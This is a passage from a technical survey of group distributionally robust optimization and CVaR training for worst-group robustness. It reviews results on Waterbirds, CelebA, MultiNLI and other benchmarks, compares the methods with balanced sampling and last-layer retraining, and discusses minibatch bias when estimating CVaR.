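A step size of 1 is only for illustration. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how safety filters for image generators treat different dialects, uses 0.01, with 12 groups defined by dialect and toxicity. At that step size, a single update would move the weights in the example only to 0.4975 and 0.5025, and reaching 0.27 and 0.73 would take a hundred updates at the same losses. Each group's weight therefore reflects its losses over all of training so far, and one unlucky batch has little effect.

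For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the procedure approaches the best possible worst-group loss. The expected error of θ averaged over T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Deep networks have no such guarantee. The procedure's run time differed from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

The number of groups, K, matters more. In the original bound, the number of examples needed for a given error grows roughly with the square of K, so twice as many groups need about four times as many examples. Later researchers reduced this to roughly linear growth, which is close to the best possible in general, as Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024) recount in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Nguyen and colleagues then improved on it for problems in which a few hard groups always have clearly higher losses than the rest. Their algorithm first samples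 every group, then only those that are currently hard. When the required error is small, the number of examples needed depends mainly on the number of hard groups.

### Why the first results were disappointing

Sagawa and colleagues started from pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and first trained them until they fitted the training data almost perfectly, as was common for image models. On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as for average-loss training. On MultiNLI it was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for average-loss training.

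A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so the two objectives can no longer favor different networks. The group weights also stop mattering, because they multiply gradients that are nearly zero.

Such a network may still have learned the shortcut. It can memorize the 56 waterbirds on land and use the background to classify every other image. Its training loss is then the same as that of a network that recognizes birds, and the two perform differently only on new images.

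Waterbirds was an exception, with worst-group accuracy rising from 60.0% to 76.9% even though both networks classified every training image correctly. A likely explanation is that many networks fit all the training images, and the group weights influence which one training produces.

### Keeping the network from fitting everything

Sagawa and colleagues then tried two kinds of regularization, methods that limit how closely a model fits its training data. The first was a penalty on large parameters, which adds λ times the sum of their squares to the loss. They raised λ from ResNet-50's usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second was early stopping. They trained the image networks for one pass through the data, instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA, and the text network for 3 passes instead of 20.

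The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, in percent:

| Dataset | Training | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Until it fits the data | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Until it fits the data | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
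| MultiNLI | Until it fits the data | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

A network under a strong penalty can't fit every training example, so the objective determines which errors remain. On CelebA, average-loss training left them in the smallest group, and its worst-group accuracy was only 40.4% on training images and 37.8% on new ones. Group DRO raised these figures to 93.4% and 86.7%. Regularization had narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so the improvement on training images extended to new ones.

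Used alone, with training still on the average loss, the strong penalty cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%. The choice of regularizer also mattered. Larger penalties did not help BERT on MultiNLI, where the whole gain came from early stopping.

### Adjusting for the size of the group

Even with a strong penalty, a model overfits small groups more than large ones. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, while accuracy on the largest group was 1.0 point lower. The group with the highest training loss is therefore not always the one on which the model will do worst in use.

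Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding an estimate of the missing test loss to each group's training loss:

min over θ of { max over g of [L_g(θ) + C/√n_g] }

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group, and C is a constant tuned by the user. The square root comes from standard bounds on overfitting, in which the gap between training and test loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. With C = 2, a group of 56 examples has 0.27 added to its loss, and a group of 3,500 has 0.03 added. The small group then counts as the worse of the two until its training loss is 0.23 lower than the large group's. The additions would have no effect in average-loss training, because they don't depend on θ and would only add a constant to the average.

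On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting worst-group errors by more than a third, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the groups' gaps were more similar, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. C = 4 was too large on Waterbirds, where it improved the small groups at the expense of the large ones. C = 2 performed best on the validation data.

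### Comparison with balanced sampling

A simpler remedy for rare groups is to draw training examples from every group equally often. This is what group DRO would do if its weights stayed at 1/K, so a comparison shows what the changing weights add. Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method's penalty and stopping time, and for group DRO also C. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the worst group first and the average in parentheses:

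| Dataset | Average-loss training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

On the two image datasets, balanced sampling achieves most of the gain. Group DRO leads it by a further 3.4 and 5.6 points, at most about two standard errors, so these results are only moderate evidence that the changing weights help. The evidence from MultiNLI is much stronger. Balanced sampling did worse there than average-loss training, apparently because it gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little. Some rare groups are easy to fit, and a weight based on size alone can't reflect that.

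Group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5 points lower than that of average-loss training on Waterbirds, 2.0 points lower on CelebA and 1.4 points lower on MultiNLI. Even small drops like these matter because the worst groups are also small. Among 10,000 photographs with CelebA's mix of people, about 85 show blond men, and group DRO would classify roughly 35 more of them correctly than average-loss training would, but it would make about 235 more errors on everyone else. Group DRO is the better choice if errors on blond men are much more harmful than other errors, or if blond men may become far more common in the photographs the model is used on, but not if all errors are equally harmful and the mix stays the same.

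The Waterbirds setup also made success easier. Sagawa and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. This validation set contains more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set does. They warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data, which is what most users would have.

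Wrong labels account for part of the remaining error. The script that built Waterbirds labels a species as a waterbird if its name contains a name such as "tern". *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that "Western" contains "tern", so the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee count as waterbirds. A corrected version of the dataset has been available since *MaskTune* (2022). In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), Jo, Kim and Chae measured a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% for group DRO with corrected labels, against 90.6% with the original ones. Correcting the labels of a few species made as much difference as replacing balanced sampling with group DRO.

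The procedure can still help when the groups are somewhat wrong. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld gender and supplied a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, along with four irrelevant ones, including eyeglasses and smiling. Together with hair color, these attributes made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the procedure was given gender and 37.8% for average-loss training. The result provides little evidence about shortcuts for which nobody has recorded even a rough proxy.

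### Why fixed weights may not be enough

Balanced sampling is only one choice of fixed weights, and a better choice might seem able to replace group DRO altogether. If the losses are convex, some set of fixed weights does lead to the DRO solution, although finding those weights amounts to solving the DRO problem. If the losses aren't convex, there may be no such weights at all. Sagawa and colleagues proved this with an example that has only two data points. In a simplified version, three models are available:

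| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

DRO selects C, whose worst loss is 0.6, while A and B each have a worst loss of 1. For any two fixed weights that add up to 1, at least one point has a weight of 0.5 or less, and the model that fails only on that point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. The weighted loss of C is always 0.6, so fixed weights never select it.

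This can't happen with convex losses, because a model with parameters halfway between those of A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points and would beat C on either objective. Deep networks lack this property, since averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a useless one. The example doesn't show how often the problem arises in real networks, and the results on the image datasets suggest that simple fixed weights can come close.

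### Changes to the algorithm in 2025 and 2026

Recent versions still alternate between updating the weights and the model, but change how the weights are updated or how a group's loss is defined. The weights may collapse onto a single group. In the two-group example, if the losses stayed at 0.2 and 1.2, five updates with a step size of 1 would give the harder group more than 99% of the weight. Putting nearly all the weight on the worst group matches the objective, but it wastes most of the data when that group is hard for any model.

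*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the group weights and equal weights. It groups lung scans by hospital in one task and by sex and diagnosis in another. The weights that maximize the penalized loss are proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ is the penalty's strength. With τ = 1, the weights in the example would settle at 0.27 and 0.73. A very large τ would keep them nearly equal, as in balanced sampling, and τ = 0 gives ordinary group DRO.

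The same work describes a side effect of batch training. A group with no examples in a batch has a loss of zero for that update, so its weight falls relative to the others even if the model performs badly on it. Under ordinary sampling, this would affect rare groups most. Sampling all groups equally reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With 12 groups and batches of 16, the settings in *Not Safe for All*, any given group would still be missing from about a quarter of the batches.

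Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) object in *STaR-DRO* that the standard update reacts to noise in single batches and gives some weight to every group, however easy. They replace each batch loss with a running average and use an update rule that can set a group's weight to exactly zero. They then convert the weights into loss multipliers, which are 1 for an easy group and higher for a hard one, up to a fixed ceiling. This is meant to preserve the training signal from easy groups, but the method divides the batch loss by the sum of the multipliers, so their share still shrinks whenever a hard group is in the same batch.

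They fine-tuned Llama language models to label messages between patients and clinicians, and scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. Compared with plain fine-tuning, standard group DRO raised the score for the main labels from 79.2 to 80.0 on the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, but lowered it by an average of 1.9 points on the three smaller models. The new version reached 81.5 on the largest model. It beat plain fine-tuning by a little over a point on two of the smaller models and made almost no difference on the smallest.

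On the 3-billion-parameter model, standard group DRO reduced the average validation loss across groups from 0.328 to 0.301, but the F1 score fell by 2.1 points. So lower group losses don't guarantee better decisions.

Jo and colleagues enlarge the uncertainty set to also cover changes within a group, by putting a Wasserstein ball around each group. Before each weight update, the algorithm shifts an example's internal representation (the output of the network's second-to-last layer) in the direction that raises its loss. The maximum shift is proportional to 1/√n_g, so small groups get the most protection, much as in Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment.

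To test this, they changed CelebA so that none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses and all of those in the test set do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original dataset to 59.8% on the changed one, while their method's fell from 90.4% to 72.1%. Group DRO lost about 30 points even though this is a mild version of the changes a deployed system may encounter, since glasses have nothing to do with hair color.

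*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) uses validation data to learn the permitted distances and the strength of a penalty on unequal group weights. On a similar version of CelebA, this method scored 82.8% on the worst group, compared with 59.2% for group DRO and 72.4% for the method of Jo and colleagues.

Learning the distances explains little of this improvement. A version that chose them by trial and error scored 82.5%, and one without any shifts in the representation scored 77.0%. More of the improvement probably comes from how the method uses the validation data. It adjusts most of the network to reduce the worst group's validation loss and fits only the last layer to the training set, so it learns from examples that group DRO uses only for choosing settings. On a dataset of toxic online comments, the method raised worst-group accuracy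 from group DRO's 34.8% to 57.4%, but average accuracy fell from 87.8% to 78.5%.

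## Checking the gain against simpler methods

Group DRO's largest gains came when it was combined with strong regularization or early stopping, pretrained networks, and settings chosen using group labels. Any of these might account for part of the gain. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gave a theoretical reason for suspicion by proving that, for some models, the weights on the examples make almost no difference to the final model if training runs long enough.

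### Why different weights can lead to the same model

The theorem covers generalized reweighting, Zhai and colleagues' term for any procedure that gives each training example a weight at each step and then reduces the weighted loss. This includes average-loss training, balanced sampling and group DRO.

The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error. The model predicts θ·x, so the gradient for one example is the input x times the prediction error. A weighted step therefore adds a multiple of each training input to θ. The weights change the multiples but not the inputs, so the total change in θ is always a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every label, so any weighting scheme that brings the training error to zero must arrive at that combination.

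For example, if the two training examples are (1, 0, 1) with label 3 and (0, 1, 1) with label 0, and training starts from θ = (0, 0, 0), it can only reach parameters of the form (a, b, a + b). Fitting both labels requires 2a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 0, so a = 2, b = −1 and θ = (2, −1, 1). The model (3, 0, 0) also fits both examples, without using the third feature. If that feature is a shortcut, (3, 0, 0) is the better model, but training cannot reach it however the examples are weighted.

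Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this on six images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, five showing a 0 and one showing a 1. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters in three ways: on the average loss, with equal total weight for each digit, and with group DRO. All three training losses and the distances between the three sets of parameters went to zero. Giving the 1 extra weight therefore changed the course of training but not the final model.

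The theorem extends to very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. For squared error, the difference between the predictions of the reweighted network and the average-loss network on any test input goes to zero as the width grows. This version assumes that every example's weight settles at a positive value. CVaR can violate this assumption because it gives no weight to examples outside the tail. The linear version covers CVaR because it only requires the training error to reach zero.

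Under the log loss, no finite parameters bring the loss to zero, and θ keeps growing. For linear classifiers, the direction of θ converges to the one that gives the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training example. This boundary doesn't depend on the example weights either. For wide networks, Zhai and colleagues proved a classification result only with a penalty on the parameters.

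Ordinary networks don't follow the theorem exactly, so it is better read as explaining a tendency. On Waterbirds, group DRO beat average-loss training by 17 points even though both networks fitted every training image. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) notes that even for two-layer linear networks, no one has rigorously shown that gradient descent reaches the best max-margin solution. Zhai, the theorem's first author, remained pessimistic, writing in a 2025 dissertation, *Contextures*, that reweighting usually does not work as expected under distribution shift.

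### How early stopping and strong penalties escape the theorem

The theorem describes the model at the end of training. Earlier in training, the weights influence which examples the model has fitted, so stopping early keeps a difference that further training would erase.

A penalty works by changing the endpoint, but only if it is large. Suppose that the training inputs are perpendicular and of length 1, training starts from zero, and the objective adds (μ/2) times the sum of the squared parameters. Setting the gradient to zero gives

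prediction on example i = label · qᵢ/(qᵢ + μ),

where qᵢ is the example's weight. Let two examples have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With μ = 0.001, the predictions reach 99.9% and 99.0% of the labels, so swapping the weights would hardly matter. With μ = 0.1, they reach 90% and 50%, and the weights matter a great deal.

Zhai and colleagues proved a general version for wide networks. If a penalized network's squared-error training loss still falls below a small number ε, its outputs differ from those of a network trained on the average loss without a penalty by at most an amount proportional to √ε, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the networks get wider. In the six-image experiment, the three methods still ended at the same point with μ = 0.1, but not with μ = 10. A penalty therefore lets the example weights affect the trained model only by making it fit the training data noticeably worse,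 as in Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA experiments.

### Balancing the groups

Group-balanced subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest and then trains on the average loss. It keeps only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and about 5,500 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Removing examples changes which parameters training can reach, so the theorem doesn't apply. In the two-example case, dropping the second example moves the solution from (2, −1, 1) to (1.5, 0, 1.5).

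In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared subsampling with group DRO. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Besides the three datasets already described, they used CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled toxic or not, with groups based on whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. The last column gives the change in the mean, in points, when they allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping.

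| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Change with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | −9.4 |
| Balanced sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | −12.0 |
| Balanced subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | −10.3 |

Group DRO's 1.7-point lead over subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, its mean is 0.9 points lower than subsampling's. Group DRO also took 39 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 5 for subsampling. The last column fits the theorem well, since the methods that reweight examples depend on regularization, while subsampling, which removes examples, barely does.

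Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI differs because its shortcut is mild. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a classifier has to learn other features. Balancing the groups would then do more harm than good, whereas group DRO can adjust its weights to the groups' losses. This explanation is a conjecture, but group DRO's 8.4-point lead over the next-best method is too large to attribute to noise.

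The average-loss row is just as important, because a weak baseline can make almost any robust method look impressive. Sagawa and colleagues measured 47.8% for average-loss training on CelebA, 41 points below group DRO. With the settings Idrissi and colleagues found, the gap is 7 points.

Small differences on CelebA should also be treated with caution because the worst group, blond men, is tiny. If they are as rare among the 19,962 test photographs as in training, the group's score depends on about 170 photographs and has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Repeating the training run doesn't reduce that error, because every run uses the same test photographs.

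Equal group sizes may not be the best mix either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a simplified mathematical model with four groups to calculate accuracy on balanced test data for a grid of training mixes. Equal groups gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes, some of them far from equal, reached at least 91.8%. In their experiments on images and text, several mixes also did about as well as equal groups. A fixed mix tuned for the dataset is therefore a fair baseline for methods that change the weights during training.

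### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute. A network that fails on waterbirds over land may still detect birds well but give the background too much weight in the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training a network on the average loss and then testing it on birds against a plain gray background. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% on the gray ones. A network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background scored 94% on gray images but 38.4% on ordinary ones.

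Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network on the average loss, without group labels.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer, by logistic regression, to a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from each group.

They repeated the last step on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results. The table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent, and the group labels each method used. The group DRO figures come from published results.

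| Method | Group labels for training examples | Use of group-labeled validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | No | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | Yes | Choosing settings | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | No | Fitting the last layer and choosing settings | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

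Last-layer retraining matches group DRO on three datasets and trails it by 3 points on MultiNLI. On CelebA it needs group labels for only the 19,867 validation images, whereas group DRO also needs them for all 162,770 training images.

The two methods also use the validation data differently, so comparing label counts isn't enough. Group DRO uses the data only to choose settings, while last-layer retraining trains on it. The Waterbirds validation set has more waterbirds on land than the training set, so the new last layer was trained on more examples of the hardest group than group DRO was. Jo and colleagues compared group DRO with a version of last-layer retraining that uses training data instead. That version scored 90.2% on Waterbirds, close to group DRO's 90.6%, but only 80.7% on CelebA, against 89.3%. Some of the success of last-layer retraining evidently comes from the new examples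 in the validation data.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, removed this advantage by retraining the last layer of both kinds of network on the same data. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the score of average-loss training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's score went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method kept an advantage of more than 1 to 2 points after retraining. Group DRO's gain on these datasets thus comes mostly from how the last layer weights the features, and hardly at all from better features.

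Better features came from using a stronger pretrained network. With that network, average-loss training followed by last-layer retraining reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA, so a comparison between methods means little if they start from different networks.

Last-layer retraining fails when the network hasn't learned the features it needs. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit on top and a photograph of a car or truck below. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to classify them well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but remained susceptible to shortcuts. Loss weights still matter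 in retraining when there are more examples than last-layer parameters, because the layer generally can't fit every example. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how best to choose the weights in that case.

### Results on broader benchmarks

Waterbirds and CelebA became popular because they contain a strong, known shortcut. Robust training has done less well on benchmarks with more varied shifts. According to Zhai and colleagues, DRO and other reweighting methods failed to improve on average-loss training in most cases on two such collections, even with early stopping. One of the two is *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts. CivilComments, a WILDS dataset, is an exception, with a 14-point gain in the last table.

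The other collection is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). A model trains on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and is tested on one it has never seen, such as sketches. None of eight alternatives beat carefully tuned average-loss training overall. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reproduces the official results, in which mean accuracy over six datasets is 70.9% for average-loss training and 70.1% for group DRO. On photographs from wildlife cameras, group DRO is 2.9 points behind.

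This result is consistent with the gains on Waterbirds, because a new domain usually isn't a mixture of the training groups. But it shows that optimizing for the worst known group doesn't generally prepare a model for unfamiliar conditions.

DomainBed also shows how much tuning matters. The mean accuracy of average-loss training over seven datasets ranged from 63.8% to 68.9%, depending on which validation data Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used to choose the settings. One dataset accounted for most of this 5.1-point range, which is several times the gap between average-loss training and group DRO. *ERM++* (2023) tuned average-loss training further and beat all the recent specialized methods on the benchmark.

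In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of methods for handling changes in group shares. They trained over 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They distinguished four kinds of shift: a shortcut correlates with the label, some attributes are rare, some labels are rare, or some attributes are entirely missing from training (an instance of the support limit). The algorithms did better than average-loss training on some of these shifts but not others.

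Yang and colleagues also found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across labels. A hair-color model can recognize more blond men by calling more men blond, but then more of its "blond" predictions are wrong. Worst-group accuracy alone can fail to reflect these added errors.

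### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) still treats it as established that giving rare classes more weight often has limited success in overparameterized models, and instead analyzes the benefits and drawbacks of undersampling. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), DRO without group structure did worse than average-loss training in some tests, with worst-group accuracy close to zero. Group DRO did better, and a version that also allows for uncertainty within each group did better still.

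Newer methods increasingly build on the simple ones. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains networks without group labels, fits a balanced last layer to each saved version, and then chooses the best version. It reports a mean worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The earlier methods' scores are the published results of the original experiments, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. The method penalizes inconsistency across inferred environments instead of using a DRO objective, so the result is not evidence for DRO.

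A more promising use of DRO is to adjust only a small part of a pretrained model. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) started with TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts labels for rows of a table by comparing them with labeled rows. In a simulation where two majority groups supplied 90% of the data, TabPFN's mean accuracy across groups was about 66%, but its worst-group accuracy was about 31%. They then applied group DRO, with groups found by clustering, to 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model) that control how much each labeled row counts. For a typical minority case, the share of attention on rows from its own group rose from 0.23 to 0.56. Across five real datasets, the method had a substantially higher mean worst-group accuracy than the original model and the other robust methods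 that used no true group labels. Like last-layer retraining, it leaves the learned features alone and changes how the model uses them.

### When the minority group itself changes

Standard test sets draw each group from the same source as the training set. In October 2025, Jo and colleagues published tests in which the minority group changes between training and testing. Group DRO's drop of about 30 points on blond men with glasses comes from these tests. They also rotated the minority group's digits by 90 degrees in a colored version of MNIST. In Waterbirds, the minority group was waterfowl over land in training and seabirds over land in testing. Each cell in the table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, on the original test and then on the shifted one.

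| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1 → 65.9 | 90.6 → 91.7 | 89.3 → 59.8 |
| Last layer refitted on training data | 59.8 → 28.0 | 90.2 → 89.2 | 80.7 → 50.3 |
| Balanced subset, expanded in stages | 72.6 → 65.3 | 90.3 → 84.4 | 91.0 → 56.3 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 73.6 → 71.8 | 90.8 → 93.7 | 90.4 → 72.1 |

The simple methods are no safer than group DRO here. The staged method had the best score on the original CelebA but lost almost 35 points when the minority changed, so a ranking on the standard test is a poor guide to which method will cope with such a change. Average accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. For group DRO on CelebA, it fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%.

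Part of the drop on CelebA may not come from the shift, because blond men with glasses may be harder to classify than other blond men even for a model trained on them. Testing the original models on the same photographs would separate the two effects.

On Waterbirds, group DRO and Jo and colleagues' method both lose a little accuracy when the minority changes. Compared with their scores on corrected labels, group DRO drops 2.4 points from 94.1%, and Jo and colleagues' method drops 1.4 points from 95.1%. Group DRO appears to improve when compared with its score on the original labels, but only because some landbirds in the original dataset are mislabeled.

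### Comparisons that a claimed improvement needs

To credit a worst-group gain to a DRO objective, researchers need to rule out the simpler explanations. With the same pretrained network and the same number of settings tried for every method, they should report:

- Average-loss training, with the penalty and stopping time chosen by worst-group validation accuracy. For group DRO, choosing by average accuracy instead cost Idrissi and colleagues 14.9 points.
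- Balanced subsampling, and the DRO procedure with its group weights fixed, first at equal values and then at the values that DRO ended with. If fixed weights do as well, changing them during training adds nothing.
- Last-layer retraining on the same group-labeled examples, applied to both the average-loss network and the DRO network. A gain that disappears after retraining came from the last layer.
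- Average accuracy and precision alongside worst-group accuracy, with the number of test examples in the worst group.
- A test with corrected labels and a changed minority group, including how a model trained without the change does on the same examples.

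## Estimating and optimizing the tail from limited data

Unlike group DRO, CVaR needs no group labels, but most examples have little or no influence on it. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.01, CVaR is the mean of the ten largest losses.

### How many examples inform the tail

With n examples, CVaR has an effective sample size of about αn. For losses between 0 and B, Mansouri shows that the error of the best CVaR estimate shrinks in proportion to B/√(αn). The error of an ordinary mean shrinks in proportion to B/√n, so at α = 0.01, it takes about 100,000 examples to estimate CVaR as precisely as 1,000 examples estimate the mean. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same effective sample size for reinforcement learning, where each episode counts as one example.

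Changing one example can also move CVaR by up to B/(αn), compared with at most B/n for the mean. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.01, that is a tenth of the range of losses. Mansouri is mainly concerned with privacy. A differentially private method adds noise to hide whether the data include any one person's record, and it must add more noise when a single record has more influence. CVaR therefore needs much more noise than the mean, and the records that are hardest to hide often belong to the rare cases that tail training is supposed to help.

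### Why small batches underestimate CVaR

Deep networks train on minibatches, small random samples of the data. The CVaR of a minibatch is on average lower than the CVaR of the data it comes from. The ten losses from the first section have a CVaR of 2.95 at α = 0.2. For batches drawn from them with replacement, the averages are:

| Batch size m | α · m | Average CVaR of a batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
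| 2 | 0.4 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

The bias arises because the threshold is chosen separately for each batch. If every batch used t = 0.5, the threshold formula would give 2.95 on average. But each batch's CVaR is the formula's minimum over t for that batch, which is never higher than the value at t = 0.5 and is often lower.

When the batch size m is less than 1/α, the cap on the weights, 1/(αm), is above 1 and has no effect, so the batch CVaR is the largest loss in the batch. With batches of 50, setting α to 0.01 or 0.0001 therefore produces the same training. Averaged over batches, an example's weight can grow by at most a factor of m, rather than 1/α, so CVaR training with batches of one is the same as average-loss training.

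Levy and colleagues proved that the bias is at most proportional to B/√(αm), and never more than B. Losses that take only two values can reach this bound, up to a constant. If the quantiles of the losses vary smoothly, the bias shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/m.

In their experiments, most batch sizes above 10 produced models close to the best achievable. The batch CVaR was biased about as much as the theory predicts, but the model that minimized it was similar to the model that minimized the true CVaR. A small batch can therefore be good enough for training and still give a misleadingly low estimate of the risk. A whole training set is also a finite sample, so its CVaR is too low on average.

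### Learning the threshold or sorting each batch

The most direct method uses the threshold formula and learns t along with the model. The gradient is then correct on average for any batch size, but it is very noisy because examples with losses below t contribute nothing to the model's gradient, while those above t contribute 1/α times their usual gradient. With α = 0.01 and t near the VaR, only about one example in 100 contributes, at 100 times its usual gradient. Reinforcement-learning methods that discard every episode outside the tail have a similar problem. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Asness, Keith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula also has a kink where the loss equals t, which slows down standard gradient methods.

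The minibatch method computes the losses in a batch, finds the worst αm, and averages their gradients, so it has no separate threshold to learn. The variance of this gradient is at most proportional to 1/(αm), but the method has the bias described above.

Levy and colleagues also studied a multilevel estimator, which removes most of the bias without always using large batches. It works as follows:

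1. Compute the CVaR gradient on a small batch, say of 10 examples.
2. Choose a larger batch size at random: 20 with probability 1/2, 40 with probability 1/4, and so on up to a maximum.
3. On a batch of that size, subtract the average of the CVaR gradients of its two halves from the CVaR gradient of the whole batch. The difference estimates how much the bias changes when the batch size doubles.
4. Divide the difference by the probability of having chosen that size, and add it to the gradient from step 1.

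The corrections add up, on average, to the gradient for the largest batch size. With a maximum batch size of 10,240, the estimator has the same bias as a batch of 10,240 examples but uses an average of about 110 per step.

The table compares how many gradients each method has to compute to get within δ of the lowest possible CVaR, or of the lowest mean loss for average-loss training. The guarantees are for convex losses and leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

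| Method | Gradients needed | Multiple of average-loss training at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 1/δ² | 1 |
| All n examples at every step | n/δ² | n |
| Threshold learned with the model | 1/(α²δ²) | 10,000 |
| Minibatch, under smoothness conditions | 1/(αδ²) | 100 |
| Multilevel | 1/(αδ²) | 100 |

Without the smoothness conditions, the minibatch guarantee can worsen to 1/(αδ⁴). Levy and colleagues proved that no method can do better than 1/(αδ²) in the worst case. The factor of 1/α fits the effective sample size, because if only a fraction α of the examples is informative, a method has to go through 1/α times as many.

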